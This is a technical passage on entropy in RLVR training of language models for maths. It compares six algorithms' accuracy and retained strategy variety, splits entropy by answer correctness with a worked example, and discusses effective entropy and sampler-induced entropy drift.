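Yu, Li and Wu tested whether entropy at least ranks training methods when the rewards are correct. They trained Qwen2.5 3B and 7B with six RLVR algorithms on the same 8,000 problems and estimated how much of the base model's variety of correct strategies survived in each trained model. The table gives their 7B results for every algorithm except Clip-Cov, whose run collapsed.

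| Algorithm | MATH-500 | Average of five tests | Pass@64 on MATH-500 | Strategy variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 19.5% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 31.7% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 33.4% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 35.7% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 31.0% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 31.4% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its accuracy with one answer per problem was about the same as GRPO's. The algorithms' ranking on this measure also changed with the test and model size, and did not follow their entropy. But GTPO had the lowest pass@64 and kept the least variety at both model sizes. As in the correlations found by Jin and colleagues, entropy was more informative about variety than about accuracy. Yu, Li and Wu used one seed and one model family, so small differences between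 algorithms may be noise.

They explain why total entropy is ambiguous by splitting it according to the checker's verdict R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$H(Y)=H(R)+p_+H(Y\mid R=1)+p_-H(Y\mid R=0)$$

Here Y is the whole answer, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that it is correct and that it is wrong. The terms measure uncertainty about success, variety among correct answers and variety among wrong ones. Suppose a model can give four correct and four wrong solutions to a problem, all equally likely, and training then makes it either mostly right or mostly wrong (values rounded).

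| | Correct | Uncertainty about success | From correct answers | From wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Mostly right | 90% | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 1.71 |
| Mostly wrong | 10% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.25 | 1.71 |

Total entropy falls by the same amount whether the model learns to solve the problem or to fail it, so distinguishing the two cases requires the split between correct and incorrect answers.

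In these experiments, all 12 trained models had higher per-token entropy on wrong rollouts than on correct ones. The difference was statistically clear for ten of them on questions with enough rollouts of both kinds. Removing entropy from wrong rollouts may therefore be harmless or useful, while removing it from correct ones can make the model lose alternative solutions.

Yu, Li and Wu also found that a covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell between successive checkpoints in 42 of 44 comparisons. This is consistent with the failure of Cui and colleagues' approximation under random rewards, because Yu, Li and Wu calculated the covariance from how much each token's score had actually changed rather than from the advantages. Their covariance describes what an update did to the model, and an update from random rewards can still favour likely tokens by chance.

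Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, turn the same distinction into a training method. Their *effective entropy* counts only correct answers:

$$\mathcal H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{y}r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, it rises from 1.04 to 1.34 when the model becomes mostly right and falls to 0.37 when it becomes mostly wrong.

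Fu and colleagues added effective entropy to the GRPO objective for two Qwen models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. With this addition, the 1.5B model averaged 50.6% accuracy on six maths tests, compared with 48.4% for plain GRPO and 48.7% with an ordinary entropy bonus. The corresponding figures for the 7B model were 61.1%, 58.9% and 59.2%. They also counted the distinct strategies in eight correct answers per method on each of 441 problems, keeping the number of correct answers equal so that higher accuracy could not inflate the count. The 7B model used an average of 2.68 strategies per problem with effective entropy, compared with 2.31 with plain GRPO.

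Effective entropy is zero both for a model that never solves a problem and for one that always writes the same correct solution, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) makes the related proposal of sustaining entropy in successful rollouts and reducing it in failed ones. Both methods depend on a checker that can identify correct rollouts. If rewards were assigned by coin flip, both methods would preserve variety in an arbitrary half of the answers.

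### Reading an entropy curve

Some changes in the entropy curve come from the training software and have little to do with the reward. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, studied how entropy changes when every advantage shifts by the same amount. If the software samples tokens with exactly the model's probabilities, the shift has almost no effect. Many systems instead exclude the least likely tokens or sample at a temperature below one, which favours likely tokens. A positive shift then lowers entropy and a negative one raises it.

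Such a shift can come from a minor choice, like whether to ignore answers that exceed the length limit or count them as failures. Wang, Steeves and Liu show that these two options can push entropy in opposite directions. In tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, entropy changed in proportion to the shift when the software excluded unlikely tokens, but showed no clear trend under exact sampling. Different sampling settings can therefore produce different entropy curves in two runs with the same rewards.

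The entropy curve is still useful as a warning. Entropy near zero means that the rollouts for each question hardly differ, which leaves the model little to learn from. A sudden rise can mean that the model is losing coherence, as in the OLMo 3 runs on mixed prompts. Response length and the share of responses with a readable final answer help identify the cause. In the Clip-Cov run that collapsed, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, while responses grew to the length limit and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

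The entropy curve shows whether the model is spreading or concentrating its probability, but not whether it is moving towards right answers. Checking that requires problems with known answers, even if the training uses none. A fixed set of problems is enough to start with. Yu, Li and Wu sampled answers to the same 200 prompts before training and at four later points, so they could track entropy separately for correct and wrong answers.
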